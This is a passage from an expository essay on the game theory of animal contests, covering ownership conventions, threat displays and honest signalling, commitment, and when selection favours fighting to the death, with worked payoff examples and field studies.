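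Takeuchi reports that researchers have rejected Bourgeois in other butterflies too, although residence still has some effect. In the hairstreak *Chrysozephyrus smaragdinus*, males that have held a territory for longer chase opponents for longer and tend to win, whatever their size or physical condition. A rule based only on ownership would not make success depend on the length of residence, so something about a male or his behaviour evidently changes while he holds the territory.

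The evidence for the opposite rule, that intruders win, is also thin. Kokko and colleagues list two species, the social spider *Oecobius civitas* and the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity. In both, residents retreated and intruders took their place. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) advises understanding paradoxical behaviour by discovering which game the animal is playing. For example, a spider that can easily find another shelter loses little by leaving, so its retreat can be explained without a convention. This would also fit Kokko and colleagues' finding that the intruder-wins rule is most likely to be stable where owners can quickly replace a lost territory.

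### Mice that divide up a maze

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by assigning the label themselves. In *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, Choe, Byun and colleagues (2017) put pairs of mice in a maze with a reward zone at each end. A round started when both mice had entered the middle. A light then marked one end at random, and the first mouse to reach it received up to five seconds of electrical stimulation in a reward centre of the brain. If the other mouse followed it in, the stimulation stopped.

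At first the mice competed for both ends. Over 20 daily sessions, many of the 19 pairs divided the maze between them, with one mouse taking the reward on the left and the other on the right. Of the 38 mice, 23 stayed out of their partner's end more often than expected by chance. Pairs that kept to the division more closely received more stimulation in total and shared it more equally.

Choe and colleagues tested whether the mice had learned that intruding would end the reward. With eight other pairs, they left the stimulation on when the second mouse came in. Nearly every round then ended with both mice in the rewarded zone, so staying away seems to have depended on the losses that intrusion caused, not only on each mouse's preference for one side.

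Since the light chose an end at random, it worked much like Maynard Smith's irrelevant label. But the mice learned the division during the experiment, so the result shows what animals can work out within a lifetime, not which inherited rules selection favours. It is also weak evidence about escalation, because the mice had little inclination to fight. Aggression occurred in 8% of sessions with brain stimulation. When five pairs of hungry mice competed for food pellets in a similar maze, it occurred in 57%, and dominant mice took an unequal share. Both the reward and the animals' hunger differed, so we cannot tell which caused the increase in fighting.

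### Retreats that nobody counts

Leimar and McNamara concluded in 2023 that owners do tend to beat intruders, and that the main reason is probably that owners are better fighters or value winning more. This is the safer conclusion from the direct evidence, because no field study described here shows intruders yielding to equally strong and equally motivated owners simply because of ownership.

Maynard Smith and Parker argued that a convention can work even if the role asymmetry it relies on has no effect on strength or value. They gave no example of such an asymmetry because they thought it unlikely that one exists. Finding that owners are slightly stronger therefore does not show that strength settles their contests. A small advantage might merely have determined which convention evolved.

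Kokko and colleagues defend conventional respect for ownership along these lines, and they also criticise how biologists collect evidence. Most studies record who wins fights, but if intruders respect ownership, most of them leave without fighting, and the observer either misses the encounter or discards it. In a study of the cichlid fish *Oreochromis mossambicus*, George Turner left out the 95% of cases in which the intruder retreated before a fight, leaving only the 5% in which the intruder had not respected ownership.

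Counting the fights that owners win can also exaggerate how much animals respect ownership. If stronger animals have gradually become the owners, they will win most fights even when intruders challenge them at every opportunity and no animal respects ownership. Kokko and colleagues interpret Kemp and Wiklund's butterfly results this way, because the males always began a contest immediately. Counting retreats can mislead too, because an animal that runs from an owner may only have been passing through.

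A better test would compare how often an animal challenges an equally strong opponent as an intruder and as an owner, before either animal has had time to become attached to the place. Theory has established that a pure ownership convention is possible, but until someone runs this test in several species, we can't be confident that such a convention is a common cause of restraint in nature.

The two explanations also lead to different results when an intruder refuses to leave. If owners are stronger, the intruder usually loses, so it makes sense for the owner to fight. If ownership is only a convention, either animal is equally likely to win, and an intruder that persists can expect a fight that both would have done better to avoid.

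### Taking turns

When the same animals meet repeatedly, the result of their last contest can also serve as the label. Under one possible rule, the previous winner is ready to escalate and the previous loser gives way, which makes one animal permanently dominant. The opposite rule swaps these roles after each contest, so the pair take turns and share the resource equally over time.

Philip Crowley found both patterns in an extended hawk-dove game. In his model, turn-taking evolved when fights were not very harmful and animals could not judge each other's strength. In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011) asked whether turn-taking could survive if animals learned about each other's strength during a fight and selection shaped how long they were willing to keep fighting. Their simulated animals differed in strength, lived in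 groups of ten and remembered each group member separately. An inherited factor determined whether winning made an animal more or less willing to escalate against the same opponent next time.

When the resource was valuable, only the dominance strategy evolved. Animals fought long enough to discover who was stronger, and the loser gave way from then on. When the resource was worth little, some populations evolved turn-taking instead. They usually fought only at their first meeting, and gave up quickly.

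Turn-takers lose out to dominance-seekers, who persist longer in fights and win the resource more often. But turn-takers do better with each other than dominance-seekers do, because they waste little on fighting. So neither strategy can spread when the other is common. This doesn't explain how turn-taking would start in a population that already settles conflicts by dominance. In half of the simulations, Franz and colleagues gave all the animals an initial tendency to become less willing to escalate after a win.

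They knew of no study that had looked for turn-taking over resources in wild animals. Biologists might easily have missed it, because a group of turn-takers has no clear hierarchy and so resembles a group whose members cannot keep each other away from food. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to record the order of wins within each pair and check whether the loser of one contest takes the next resource unopposed.

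## Do threat displays reveal strength or determination?

Ownership can settle a contest even if neither animal learns anything about the other. Many contests, though, begin with displays, in which the rivals roar, shake a web or push against each other. An animal that read these displays correctly could avoid most of the fights it would otherwise lose. It might learn how strong its opponent is, or how far its opponent is prepared to go. The stronger animal isn't always the more determined one, because a large, well-fed animal may care little about food for which a small, hungry one would risk injury.

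Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalled that when game theory reached biology, students of animal behaviour explained everything by differences in motivation. He once felt he had to point out that an antelope caught by a cheetah had not simply lacked the will to escape.

### How rivals measure each other

Strength is easier to display honestly than determination, because a weak animal often cannot fake strength. A large toad has a deeper croak than a small one because of the physics of sound, so a small toad cannot sound like a much larger one. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, calls this kind of signal an *index*. Leimar and McNamara regard a red deer stag's roar as equally well-established evidence of his size or strength.

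Harmless fighting can also reveal strength. Maynard Smith and Price thought that in most species the animals that do well in harmless fighting also do well in dangerous fighting. Their simulated animals probed at random, but a real animal could mainly attack rivals it had outpushed and leave early when a rival was clearly superior.

In 1974 Geoffrey Parker proposed that the main purpose of display is to assess which animal would win a fight. He accepted that animals retaliate, but argued that selection will shape the harmless part of a contest to reveal who would win the dangerous part. Suppose the prize is worth 4, the loser suffers an injury worth −10, and a pushing match shows that one animal would win nine times in ten. Fighting would be worth 2.6 to that animal and −8.6 to its opponent, so the opponent leaves. The stronger animal doesn't need to be committed to escalating, because it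 would benefit from carrying out its threat.

Parker still expected some contests to become dangerous. When two animals are nearly equal, a harmless trial may not reveal a decisive advantage, and each may overestimate its chances of winning.

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar turned this idea into the *sequential assessment game*, which proceeds as follows:

1. The contestants begin with only a rough idea of which of them is stronger.
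2. Each round of display or pushing gives each animal a new estimate of the difference, with some random error. It also takes time and energy.
3. Each animal combines its estimates, much as a surveyor averages repeated measurements, so its error shrinks.
4. An animal leaves once it is sufficiently sure that it is the weaker one. Otherwise it stays for another round.

Suppose a stag can estimate the difference in weight between himself and his rival from a single round with a standard error of 10 kg. If the rival is 20 kg heavier, the stag will misjudge who is heavier only 2% of the time after one round. If the rival is just 5 kg heavier, he will be wrong 31% of the time after one round, and he needs 16 rounds to reduce that figure to 2%. Halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds needed, so closely matched animals should have the longest contests.

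Threat displays usually reveal strength or determination. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, cites experiments on cichlid fish, spiders and caddis fly larvae in which contests were most demanding when the opponents were closely matched.

If animals have several ways to test each other, the game also predicts the order in which they use them. Displays that take little effort but give only rough information should come first, because they are enough to expose a large difference. More demanding and informative tests should follow only if the contestants are still in doubt. Contests between male *Nannacara anomala*, a cichlid fish, broadly follow this pattern. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk in parallel, and lock antlers only if neither has left.

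Leimar and McNamara describe the agreement with the cichlid data as qualitative. They also note that contests in some species have no clear phases, and that no model has conclusively explained when and why phases occur. These reservations are more persuasive because Leimar helped to invent the game.

Researchers can sometimes fake an index that the animal cannot fake. Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web vibrate it early in the contest, which reveals any difference in mass, and the smaller spider then retreats. Maynard Smith reported that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner, though he gave no figures for how often this works. The weight presumably doesn't make the spider better at biting, so these contests seem to depend on apparent mass rather than a direct test of fighting ability.

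### Does the loser compare itself with the winner?

The sequential assessment game assumes that animals learn about the difference between them. Critics consider this unrealistic for many contests, in which an animal may learn mainly about its own strength and condition, or mainly about its opponent's. The spider experiment doesn't show which kind of learning occurred, because the opponent may have felt heavier vibrations, or the loaded spider may have felt heavier itself and stayed longer.

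Long contests between equals also do not prove that animals compare themselves with their opponents, because closer matches can last longer without any such comparison. Suppose each animal persists for a number of minutes equal to its own size, regardless of its opponent. The contest ends when the smaller one gives up, so animals of sizes 10 and 4 compete for 4 minutes, while animals of sizes 10 and 9 compete for 9 minutes.

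Contests between equally sized animals can help distinguish the two explanations. If animals ignore their opponents and persist for one minute per unit of size, two of size 4 should stop after 4 minutes and two of size 10 after 10. If they compare themselves with each other, both pairs should fight for about the same time. Briffa's study of wars used a related comparison of the winner's and loser's strength.

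Whether a display reveals strength or determination affects what it is for. An animal that leaves a contest when it is tired, whatever its opponent does, is not responding to a signal of the opponent's strength. According to Leimar and McNamara, game theorists have not yet explored what happens when contestants learn mostly about one side.

### Weapons that become displays

If rivals retreat from large weapons, an animal that has them can win contests without injuring anyone. The biologist Douglas Emlen concluded that animal weapons tend to start as short, sharp horns, fangs or tusks that are small but very dangerous. Later versions are usually much larger and more complex, and rivals are more likely to use them to judge an opponent's status. Leimar and McNamara infer that many species' weapons have evolved away from causing damage and towards display, head-butting and pushing.

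This may also explain the Arabian oryx's awkward horns, which could work well enough for display or wrestling. An oryx that retreats from a stronger opponent avoids a fight it would probably lose, so fear of retaliation is not its only reason for restraint.

The trend has exceptions. Weapons have remained efficient at killing in species whose fights are dangerous, such as honeybees, whose queens sting each other to death.

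### Feigned fury and elephants in musth

Determination is harder to verify than size. An animal that will fight to the end may look exactly like one that will retreat at the first wound. Because other animals avoid reckless fighters, an animal can gain by looking reckless. Maynard Smith and Price thought this might explain why the threat displays of some species look like maniacal rage. The payoffs in their model give a rough estimate of how common bluffing must be before it is worthwhile to challenge an animal that looks reckless.

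Suppose a pretender runs away when attacked. Attacking a furious-looking animal then earns 80 if it is pretending and averages −19.5 if it is a real Hawk, while running away earns 19.5 in either case. Attacking is better once more than about 39% of the furious-looking animals are pretending. Below that level, running away is better, so pretenders prosper. Opponents should therefore be somewhat wary of rage, without assuming that it is real.

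Rivals might not discount an animal's fury if it came with a sign that others could not copy. Maynard Smith and Price suggested *musth*, a periodic state in adult male elephants, as an example. Glands at the temples release a dark brown fluid that runs down the face, and other elephants can see and smell it. They avoid a bull in musth because he is dangerous, and he may rise in rank for some time after musth ends.

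Maynard Smith and Price did not explain why a calm elephant could not evolve to produce the musth fluid. If bulls could secrete it without becoming aggressive, selection would favour those that did, because rivals would defer to them without a fight. The fluid is a reliable sign of aggression only if something links the two, such as a hormone that causes both. They offered musth only as a possible example of such a sign.

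### Announcing that one will persist

Maynard Smith asked in 1974 whether an animal in a war of attrition should tell its opponent how long it intends to continue. Because announcements that could be false would not settle the contest, he considered an animal that announces its true limit and cannot change it afterwards.

An animal that announces its limit does no better than any other animal with a fixed limit if its opponents ignore the announcement. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the animal announces that it will lose up to 15 before giving up. An opponent that heeded the announcement would have reason to give up, because it would have to lose 15 to gain 10. If opponents ignore it, the animal wins 78% of its contests but gains nothing on average. Two such announcers average −10 against each other, so they cannot spread.

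Announcing a low limit is worse still, because an opponent that knows the animal will leave at 3 can wait and take the prize after losing only 3. Maynard Smith concluded that selection will oppose any tendency for the intensity of a display to reveal how long an animal will persist.

However, his argument has a gap when high announcements are true. Animals that ignore a genuine limit of 15 lose about 5.5 on average against the announcer, whereas an animal that believed it and left would lose nothing. If committed announcers kept appearing, selection would favour believers, and each announcer would then take the whole prize from a believer without a struggle. Announcers would increase until they met each other too often. Ignoring a true threat is also a kind of commitment, and it fails subgame perfection just as a Retaliator's attack on a Hawk does.

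The argument is more convincing when nothing forces an animal to do what it has signalled. Maynard Smith found some support in M. J. A. Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. The contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser showed no consistent difference in behaviour until near the end. But the model cannot explain why the fish use so many different displays if all they have to do is persist.

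### When a false threat meets a real one

In 1985, Enquist challenged the view that threats cannot reliably reveal determination. An animal that exaggerates its determination may frighten some opponents away, but it risks attack by one that really is determined. If such attacks are harmful enough, honesty is the better strategy.

Hurd (1997) analyses a version of Enquist's model in which the signals indicate strength. Half the animals are strong and half weak, and each knows only its own strength. Both show a signal at the same moment, such as a dark or a pale patch of feathers. Suppose strong animals show dark and weak ones pale. An animal attacks an opponent that shows the same signal as its own. A weak animal flees from a dark opponent, while a strong animal pauses before attacking a pale one, which gives the opponent time to leave.

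Let the prize be worth 4. A fight between equals costs each of them 1, and an attack by a stronger animal costs the victim 5, whether it fights or flees. A weak animal then earns:

| Signal shown by a weak animal | Against a strong rival | Against a weak rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale (honest) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dark (false) | −5 | 4 | −0.5 |

The strong rival attacks the bluffer because it expects a fight with an equal, from which it would gain 1 on average. Honesty in this model therefore does not depend on animals being willing to punish bluffers in fights they expect to leave them worse off. Drift also does not threaten honesty in the way it threatens retaliation, because strong animals keep meeting and attacking each other.

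The signals also need no connection with strength. Pale could mean strong and dark weak, as long as everyone followed the same convention.

But bluffing can easily become better than honesty for a weak animal. If the prize were worth 10, a bluffer would average 2.5 and an honest weak animal 2. With a prize of 4, bluffing would also do better if fewer than three in eight rivals were strong. Hurd considers his results most relevant to minor contests, such as those over a few seeds at a bird feeder, where the harm from one quick peck can exceed the value of the prize.

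The same reasoning can apply to determination if the rival is hungry rather than strong. Leimar and McNamara report that more motivated birds tend to use more extreme threats, but the models do not match the details of the birds' behaviour. Real contests can include long sequences of different threats, and threats do not always come before attacks.

### Bluffing with a soft shell

Some threats, such as approaching a rival or spreading weapons, leave the animal open to a counterattack. Biologists call this a *vulnerability handicap*. The display uses little energy, but the animal may be badly injured if its opponent strikes.

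Mantis shrimps, crustaceans with powerful striking limbs, are a good test of whether such a risk prevents bluffing. They must shed their hard shells to grow. Hurd describes how a newly moulted arthropod may wave a large claw even though the claw is useless in a fight and easily damaged. A 1983 paper in *Science* by R. Steger and R. L. Caldwell, listed in the mantis shrimp bibliography *Stomatopod References*, identifies bluffing as a defence strategy of newly moulted animals.

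Danger deters bluffers only if intruders attack often enough. Suppose a resident holds a shelter worth 4 and must either threaten an intruder or leave with nothing. If the intruder attacks, a hard-shelled resident averages −3, as in a fight between two Hawks, while a soft-shelled one suffers an injury that costs 10. A hard-shelled resident gains by threatening if intruders retreat from more than 43% of threats, but a soft-shelled one gains only if they retreat from more than 71%. If intruders retreat 60% of the time, only hard-shelled residents should threaten.

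However, intruders will adjust to the proportion of bluffs. An intruder that attacks gains 4 if the resident is soft and loses 3 on average if it is not, so it should leave as long as fewer than 43% of threatening residents are soft. If only 10% are soft, every intruder does best to leave, so soft residents can bluff safely.

Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons modelled such threats by mantis shrimps in 1995. In their model, honest and deceptive animals use the same display, so the receiver can respond only to what the display means on average. Hurd compares this to a city where 5% of twenty-dollar bills are counterfeit, and people still accept the bills but treat each one as worth nineteen dollars.

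Hurd's 1997 paper criticises this model because only one animal signals and the other just reacts. The model therefore cannot describe contests in which both animals display and respond to each other. The objection seems more serious for two roaring stags than for a resident in its shelter threatening an intruder.

Threats can deter intruders even when most of them are bluffs. If a hard-shelled resident always inflicted an injury that reduced the intruder's payoff by 10, intruders would do better to retreat unless more than 71% of threats were bluffs. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) make the general point in *A general signalling theory* that signals need not be honest, even on average, to persist.

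### Must an honest signal be wasteful?

Számadó and colleagues mainly argue against the *handicap principle*, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. Zahavi argued that signals are reliable because they are wasteful, as when a rich person proves his wealth by squandering money. Many biologists accepted this idea after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to confirm it.

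Számadó and colleagues argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. In the model, a low-quality male signals weakly because a stronger signal would reduce his survival more than it would improve his mating success. His honesty depends on what he would lose by exaggerating, not on how much survival honest males give up to signal.

Suppose roaring faster would deter enough rivals to add 3 units to any stag's fitness, but the extra effort would subtract 2 units from a strong stag's fitness and 5 from a weak stag's. Only the strong stag would gain by roaring faster. If the effort didn't reduce the strong stag's fitness at all, his roar would be just as honest, because the weak stag would still lose fitness by copying it.

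Making a signal wasteful can reverse its meaning. In the example with dark and pale feathers, suppose a strong animal loses 0.5 when it fights a weak one. It averages 2.5 by showing dark, or 2.25 by showing pale and then attacking. If dark feathers reduced fitness by 0.4, strong animals would do better by showing pale, and dark would no longer be an honest signal of strength. The opposite convention, in which weak animals wear the wasteful feathers, would remain stable. A strong animal loses little when others take it for a weak one, because it can still win by force.

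According to Számadó and colleagues' alternative, *signalling trade-off theory*, signals are honest when animals in different conditions face different trade-offs between the benefits and disadvantages of signalling. Because the benefits can differ, an animal can reveal determination as well as strength. Suppose approaching a rival wins the food but involves a risk worth −3 to any animal. If the food is worth 5 to a hungry animal and 1 to a well-fed one, only the hungry animal should approach, even if they are equally strong.

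They consider the evidence sufficient to reject the handicap principle completely, and list deer antlers among the famous examples where studies failed to support it. Hurd was more cautious in 2010, writing that handicaps, indices and conventional signals each had some empirical support. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a handicap. The trade-off theory explains more precisely why exaggeration fails, but it is very general, and a biologist still has to measure what a particular animal would gain and lose by a false threat.

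### Is a threat a commitment?

An animal can honestly signal determination without committing itself to anything. The hungry animal in the last example approaches because the food is worth the risk. If the risk suddenly doubled, it would do better to leave, even though it had already approached.

*Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment*, a 2001 volume edited by Randolph Nesse, examines whether nonhuman animals use commitment strategies, chiefly through threats and signs of non-aggression. One way to test this is to measure how well threats predict attacks. In 1979 Peter Caryl reviewed the threat displays of birds and found that few, if any, led to an attack more than half the time. A single display might predict attack and retreat equally well. Hurd reports that later reviewers found a consistent but weak link between threats and further aggression.

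These figures do not show that most threats are bluffs, because an animal has no reason to attack if its threat has already made the opponent leave. The relevant evidence is what the threatening animal does when its opponent stays.

In *Honest signaling of intentions*, Laidre (2005) examined this question in mandrills, large monkeys that live in groups. Dominant animals' threats against subordinates worked less than half the time. When a threat failed, the dominant animal was significantly more likely to direct further aggression at the subordinate. Subordinates' threats rarely worked, and other mandrills generally ignored them.

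Laidre concluded that mandrills' threats were honest because the monkeys recognised each other and remembered past encounters. Recognition and memory can also sustain a reputation for fighting back. He found little support for the idea that vulnerability to retaliation kept threats honest, because the targets almost never retaliated. But riskier threats worked better, and mandrills were less likely to use the riskiest ones against more dominant animals.

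He describes the dominant animals' persistence as an honest commitment to the conflict. That persistence is weaker evidence of a commitment to escalate, which requires an animal to fight when yielding would be better. A dominant mandrill that pursues a subordinate risks little if subordinates hardly ever fight back.

Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, distinguish subjective from objective commitment. A *subjective commitment* rests on emotions and values, as when a person is too angry to stop. An *objective commitment* rests on an action that changes the person's later options, as when a driver in the game of Chicken throws out her steering wheel. They argue that signals of objective commitment are more reliable, since emotions can fade.

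An animal's rage resembles a subjective commitment. iCog's *How can I credibly commit to others?* gives uncontrollable rage during a fight as a reason to believe that an individual will not give up. Moving within striking distance is closer to an objective commitment, because it makes retreat less safe. Musth fits neither category well. Fessler and Quintelier define commitment as choosing one of several options, and a bull elephant presumably does not choose to enter musth. Selection might still favour musth because of how it affects the bull's opponents.

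In *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) treat opponents knowing who is committed as a prerequisite for commitment to evolve. They use the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Suppose the sum is 10 and proposers normally offer 1. A responder known to reject anything below 4 will be offered 4, but one whose commitment goes unrecognised will be offered 1, reject it and get nothing. This commitment is therefore an advantage only if proposers recognise it in more than a quarter of encounters.

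Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that anger and vengefulness evolved in humans because they helped people commit, and that such commitments can evolve even if they harm the common good. They suspect that other animals have fewer occasions to commit, because humans more often have to plan ahead and work together in ways that others can exploit.

Evidence of commitment would have to come from animals that keep fighting after meeting unexpectedly strong resistance, when equally strong and hungry animals without the commitment would leave. Dominant mandrills rarely meet such resistance, and a soft-shelled mantis shrimp that threatens an intruder is in no condition to keep fighting.

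## When does selection favour fighting to the death?

Some animals keep fighting whatever resistance they meet, and they may do so without any commitment to escalate. When young honeybee queens emerge, at most one can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death. A queen that yielded would have no colony and no offspring, so she would gain nothing by leaving. More generally, according to Leimar and McNamara, dangerous fighting should evolve when winning now is worth a lot compared with the offspring an animal could still have later.

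### What a loser could still gain

Suppose that the prize adds V offspring and that an animal that survives the contest can expect F more later in life. If it retreats, it keeps F. If it fights to the death, it wins with probability *q* and then has V + F, and otherwise it has nothing. Fighting is better when

*q*(V + F) > F, or *q* > F/(V + F)

With a prize of 4, the expected numbers of offspring are:

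| Later offspring (F) | If it retreats | If it fights with an even chance | If it fights with a one-in-five chance | Chance of winning that makes fighting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 2.8 | above 71% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | above 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | above 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.9 | above 11% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | any |

An animal that dies in a fight loses the offspring it could still expect to have, F, so F replaces the cost of injury, C, in the hawk-dove game. When F is less than the value of the prize, V, selection favours a population of Hawks, which always escalate. For the same prize, an animal should therefore fight an equal opponent if it can expect only one more offspring, but retreat if it can expect ten.

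Enquist and Leimar studied this trade-off in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), using a version of their sequential assessment game in which a fight can end in death or retreat. One important factor in the model is the value of the prize relative to the value of the animal's future.

The table suggests why learning about an opponent sometimes fails to prevent a death. If an animal needs a 71% chance of winning to justify a fight, two opponents can't both have it, so at least one should leave when it has learned enough. If it needs only 20%, opponents with chances of 70% and 30% should both stay, even if they know the odds exactly. If losers have no future, nothing an animal learns about its rival could make leaving the better choice. Moore et al. (2008) cite Enquist and Leimar for the related prediction that animals will fight without assessing their opponents when they risk a great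 deal for a very valuable prize.

An animal that would still choose to fight if it reconsidered at every moment does not need a commitment to escalate. A Hawk with ten offspring still to come, fighting an equal for a prize of 4, is committed, because it keeps fighting when it would do better to leave. A fatal fight is therefore not in itself evidence that selection has favoured commitment.

### Two exceptions from 1973

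Maynard Smith and Price had already described how a lack of future prospects could produce all-out fighting. In their simulation, an animal that retreated unhurt lost nothing, but they pointed out that Hawk would become the best strategy if retreating were as damaging as a serious injury, at −100. This would be the case in a species where each animal fights once in its life and its reproduction depends entirely on the result. Among Hawks, a Mouse would then average −80.5 instead of 19.5, while a Hawk would still average −19.5.

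In a long-lived species with many chances to mate, an injury might score −500. A Hawk among Hawks would then average about −220, while a Mouse would still get 19.5 by running away.

Their other exception, which does not depend on the future, arises if each dangerous move has a 90% chance of causing a serious injury, instead of 10%. When two animals exchange blows, the one that strikes first then wins 91% of the time, up from 53%, because its opponent can seldom strike back. A Retaliator always lets its opponent strike first, so a Hawk would average about 63 against it, while Retaliators average 29 against each other, and Hawks would spread.

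Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Hawk would be an ESS under these conditions, but this requires a change in their rules. Striking first is enough of an advantage to defeat retaliation, but it does not make fighting better than escaping safely. Their Mouse always escapes before it can be hurt, so it would still get 19.5 against a Hawk, while Hawks would average about −10 against each other. Hawk is stable only if the first blow usually lands before the victim can leave.

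They thought such species were probably rare, because kin selection would oppose excessively dangerous weapons. Honeybee queens fight to the death even though they are likely to be relatives. Full sisters in bees share three quarters of their genes by descent, so if inheriting the colony is worth 1 to a queen, her sister's inheriting it is worth 0.75 to her. Yielding gives her 0.75, and a fight at even odds gives her an average of 0.875. She would do better to yield only if the fight had more than a one-in-seven chance of killing both. Less closely related queens have even less reason to yield.

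### Wasps, worms and spiders

Male fig wasps fight over the females in the fig where they emerge, and their mandibles are efficient weapons. Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison across species in which severe injuries were more common where fewer females emerged in a fig. This fits the theory, since a loser has less chance of finding another mate when females are few. But the species may differ in other ways that affect fighting, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within a single species would be.

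Males of the parasitic worm *Steinernema longicaudum* can develop in two ways. Some invade an insect as infective juveniles and mature there. Their descendants can develop directly inside the dead insect, without passing through the infective stage. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports that one male killed the other in more than half of the pairs that had developed from infective juveniles, but that there was little evidence of killing in pairs that had developed directly.

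The founding males compete for a much larger reward. One dead insect can support several generations and up to 300,000 worms, and a founder that kills the few other males can have all the founding females to himself. Later generations contain many males. If each fight is even, a male has a 50% chance of defeating one rival but only about a 0.1% chance of defeating ten in a row. Killing one rival out of many also helps the other surviving males, who took no risk in that fight.

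Both kinds of male met a single opponent in these tests, so the number of rivals present cannot explain the difference. The readiness to kill seems to depend on how a male developed, and his development normally indicates how many rivals he will face. The researchers watched males kill each other in drops of insect blood but could not see inside a living host. They inferred that males kill each other there too, because males in recently invaded insects died at four times the rate of females.

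*Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* attributes deadly fights in a small wasp to the males' short lives. Males survive only five to eight days in the field, so each mating may be a large part of a male's lifetime success. But a short life does not guarantee this, since a male that could mate many times in a week would still have much to lose. Counting how often losers later mate would be a better test than measuring how long they live.

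Some fights between male bowl and doily spiders end in death and others in retreat. Males rarely if ever eat, so a female's eggs are their only important resource. For *Competitive Mate Foraging in the Bowl and Doily Spider (Frontinella pyramitela)*, Austad sterilised some males with X-rays and mated each female with one sterile and one normal male to find out whose sperm she used. The first male to mate fertilised essentially all of her eggs. A male that arrives second therefore gains almost nothing, and Austad argues that leaving for another web raises a male's risk of being eaten.

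Austad then staged fights in which he varied the males' relative strength and the value of the female to each. Stronger males won when she was worth the same to both, and fights lasted longer when the males were closely matched. When the males were equally strong, the one with more to gain from her won. These results support the idea that males weigh both their chances of winning and the female's value, but they do not alone explain why some fights are fatal.

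Leimar and McNamara point to a version of the sequential assessment game that includes dangerous fighting. Researchers fitted its parameters to data on these spiders, and the fitted model also predicted whether a contest would end with a lethal injury or with one male giving up. Of the work covered here, this most closely links the theory of fatal fighting to measurements of real contests. However, the model is easier to match to the data because its parameters come from fights in the same species. A harder test would be to predict the death rate in a population where females are easier to find.

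Male and female jumping spiders of the species *Phidippus clarus* fight differently. Males display first, which often prevents physical contact. Females skip the displays, bite almost at once and often fight until one is dead or badly hurt. Damian Elias and his colleagues could not predict the winner of these fights from any measure of size or strength, whereas strength usually decides fights between male bowl and doily spiders.

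According to the Ecological Society of America's *Female jumping spiders fight to the death*, Elias and colleagues attribute the difference between how females and males fight to nests. Females build nests of silk and leaves, where they wait as they approach maturity, while males wander between nests looking for mates. A female that retreats may lose a nest she cannot replace in time, whereas a male can try the next one.

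A female that keeps fighting for her nest while she is losing badly may be committed to escalating, or she may have little reason to leave because she would probably fail to breed elsewhere. Her persistence shows commitment if she could build another nest and breed almost as well, because she would then leave more offspring by yielding. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring how many offspring females produce after losing their nests.

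### The desperado effect

An animal's prospects after a defeat also depend on how others settle their contests. Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that a convention meant to prevent fighting can leave some animals with nothing to lose, which he called the *desperado effect*.

Suppose that only territory owners breed and that a territory is worth 4 offspring. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory has to find a vacant one. If it has a 5% chance of doing so before it dies, it can expect 0.2 offspring. Attacking an owner with an even chance of winning gives it an average of 2, even if defeat means death. If owners win nine fights in ten, attacking still gives it 0.4, twice as much as waiting. Selection favours respecting ownership only if the animal's chance of winning a fight is lower than its chance of finding a vacancy.

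Respect for ownership can break down as a convention even when owners are much stronger. The Bourgeois strategy is stable only if V is less than C, and Grafen objected that both depend on how the population behaves. Where animals respect ownership, V is high because a new owner is likely to keep its territory for a long time. C is low because an intruder that retreats has little chance of breeding, so it gives up little by risking death. Where territories change hands often, V is lower, and C is higher because a loser that survives may win another territory later.

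The effect requires territories to last, breeding to depend on having one, and vacancies to be rare. The sunspots of speckled wood butterflies do not meet these conditions, because they disappear within hours and new ones keep forming. Grafen also discussed male lions, which Maynard Smith had given as an example of respect for ownership. A male lion that yields one female to another male can expect to find others, so dying in a fight would deprive him of later chances to mate.

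Other conventions can also create desperados. If the larger adult always wins and adults do not grow, the smallest adult will lose every contest for the rest of its life. Grafen called an asymmetry *divisive* if respecting it leaves some animals permanently on the losing side from some point in their lives. A rule that favours the young is divisive because old animals can no longer benefit from it, whereas a rule that favours older animals is not, because a young animal that avoids injury will eventually benefit.

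Kokko and colleagues' model of territory owners and floaters suggests a limit to the desperado effect. Deaths in fights leave fewer floaters to compete for each vacancy, so waiting can become worthwhile again before respect for ownership disappears entirely. Complete respect can last if owners often die from other causes, because their deaths create the vacancies that Grafen's argument assumes are rare.

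Like the queens, a desperado does not have to be committed to fighting. It attacks because waiting is worse, and it would stop if a vacant territory appeared beside it. Better prospects for losers could therefore reduce such attacks. The threat of worse injuries would have little effect, because the animal already expects to die if it loses.

### Does retaliation still matter?

Leimar and McNamara conclude that an animal's life history, not the threat of retaliation, determines when fighting is dangerous, and they consider the question of when to expect dangerous fights essentially resolved. The honeybee queens are good evidence for part of this claim. Each queen faces an opponent that will sting back, yet neither withdraws. Even certain retaliation cannot deter an animal that would gain nothing by holding back.

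Future prospects cannot explain restraint on their own, though, because an animal puts them at risk by attacking only if its opponent might fight back. Suppose an animal expects 10 more offspring and competes for a prize that would add 4. If its opponents never fight back, it gains 4 by attacking and an average of 2 by displaying, so selection favours attacking despite its future prospects. If half of them retaliate, and it is equally likely to win or die in each fight, it gains an average of only 0.5 by attacking and still gains 2 by displaying.

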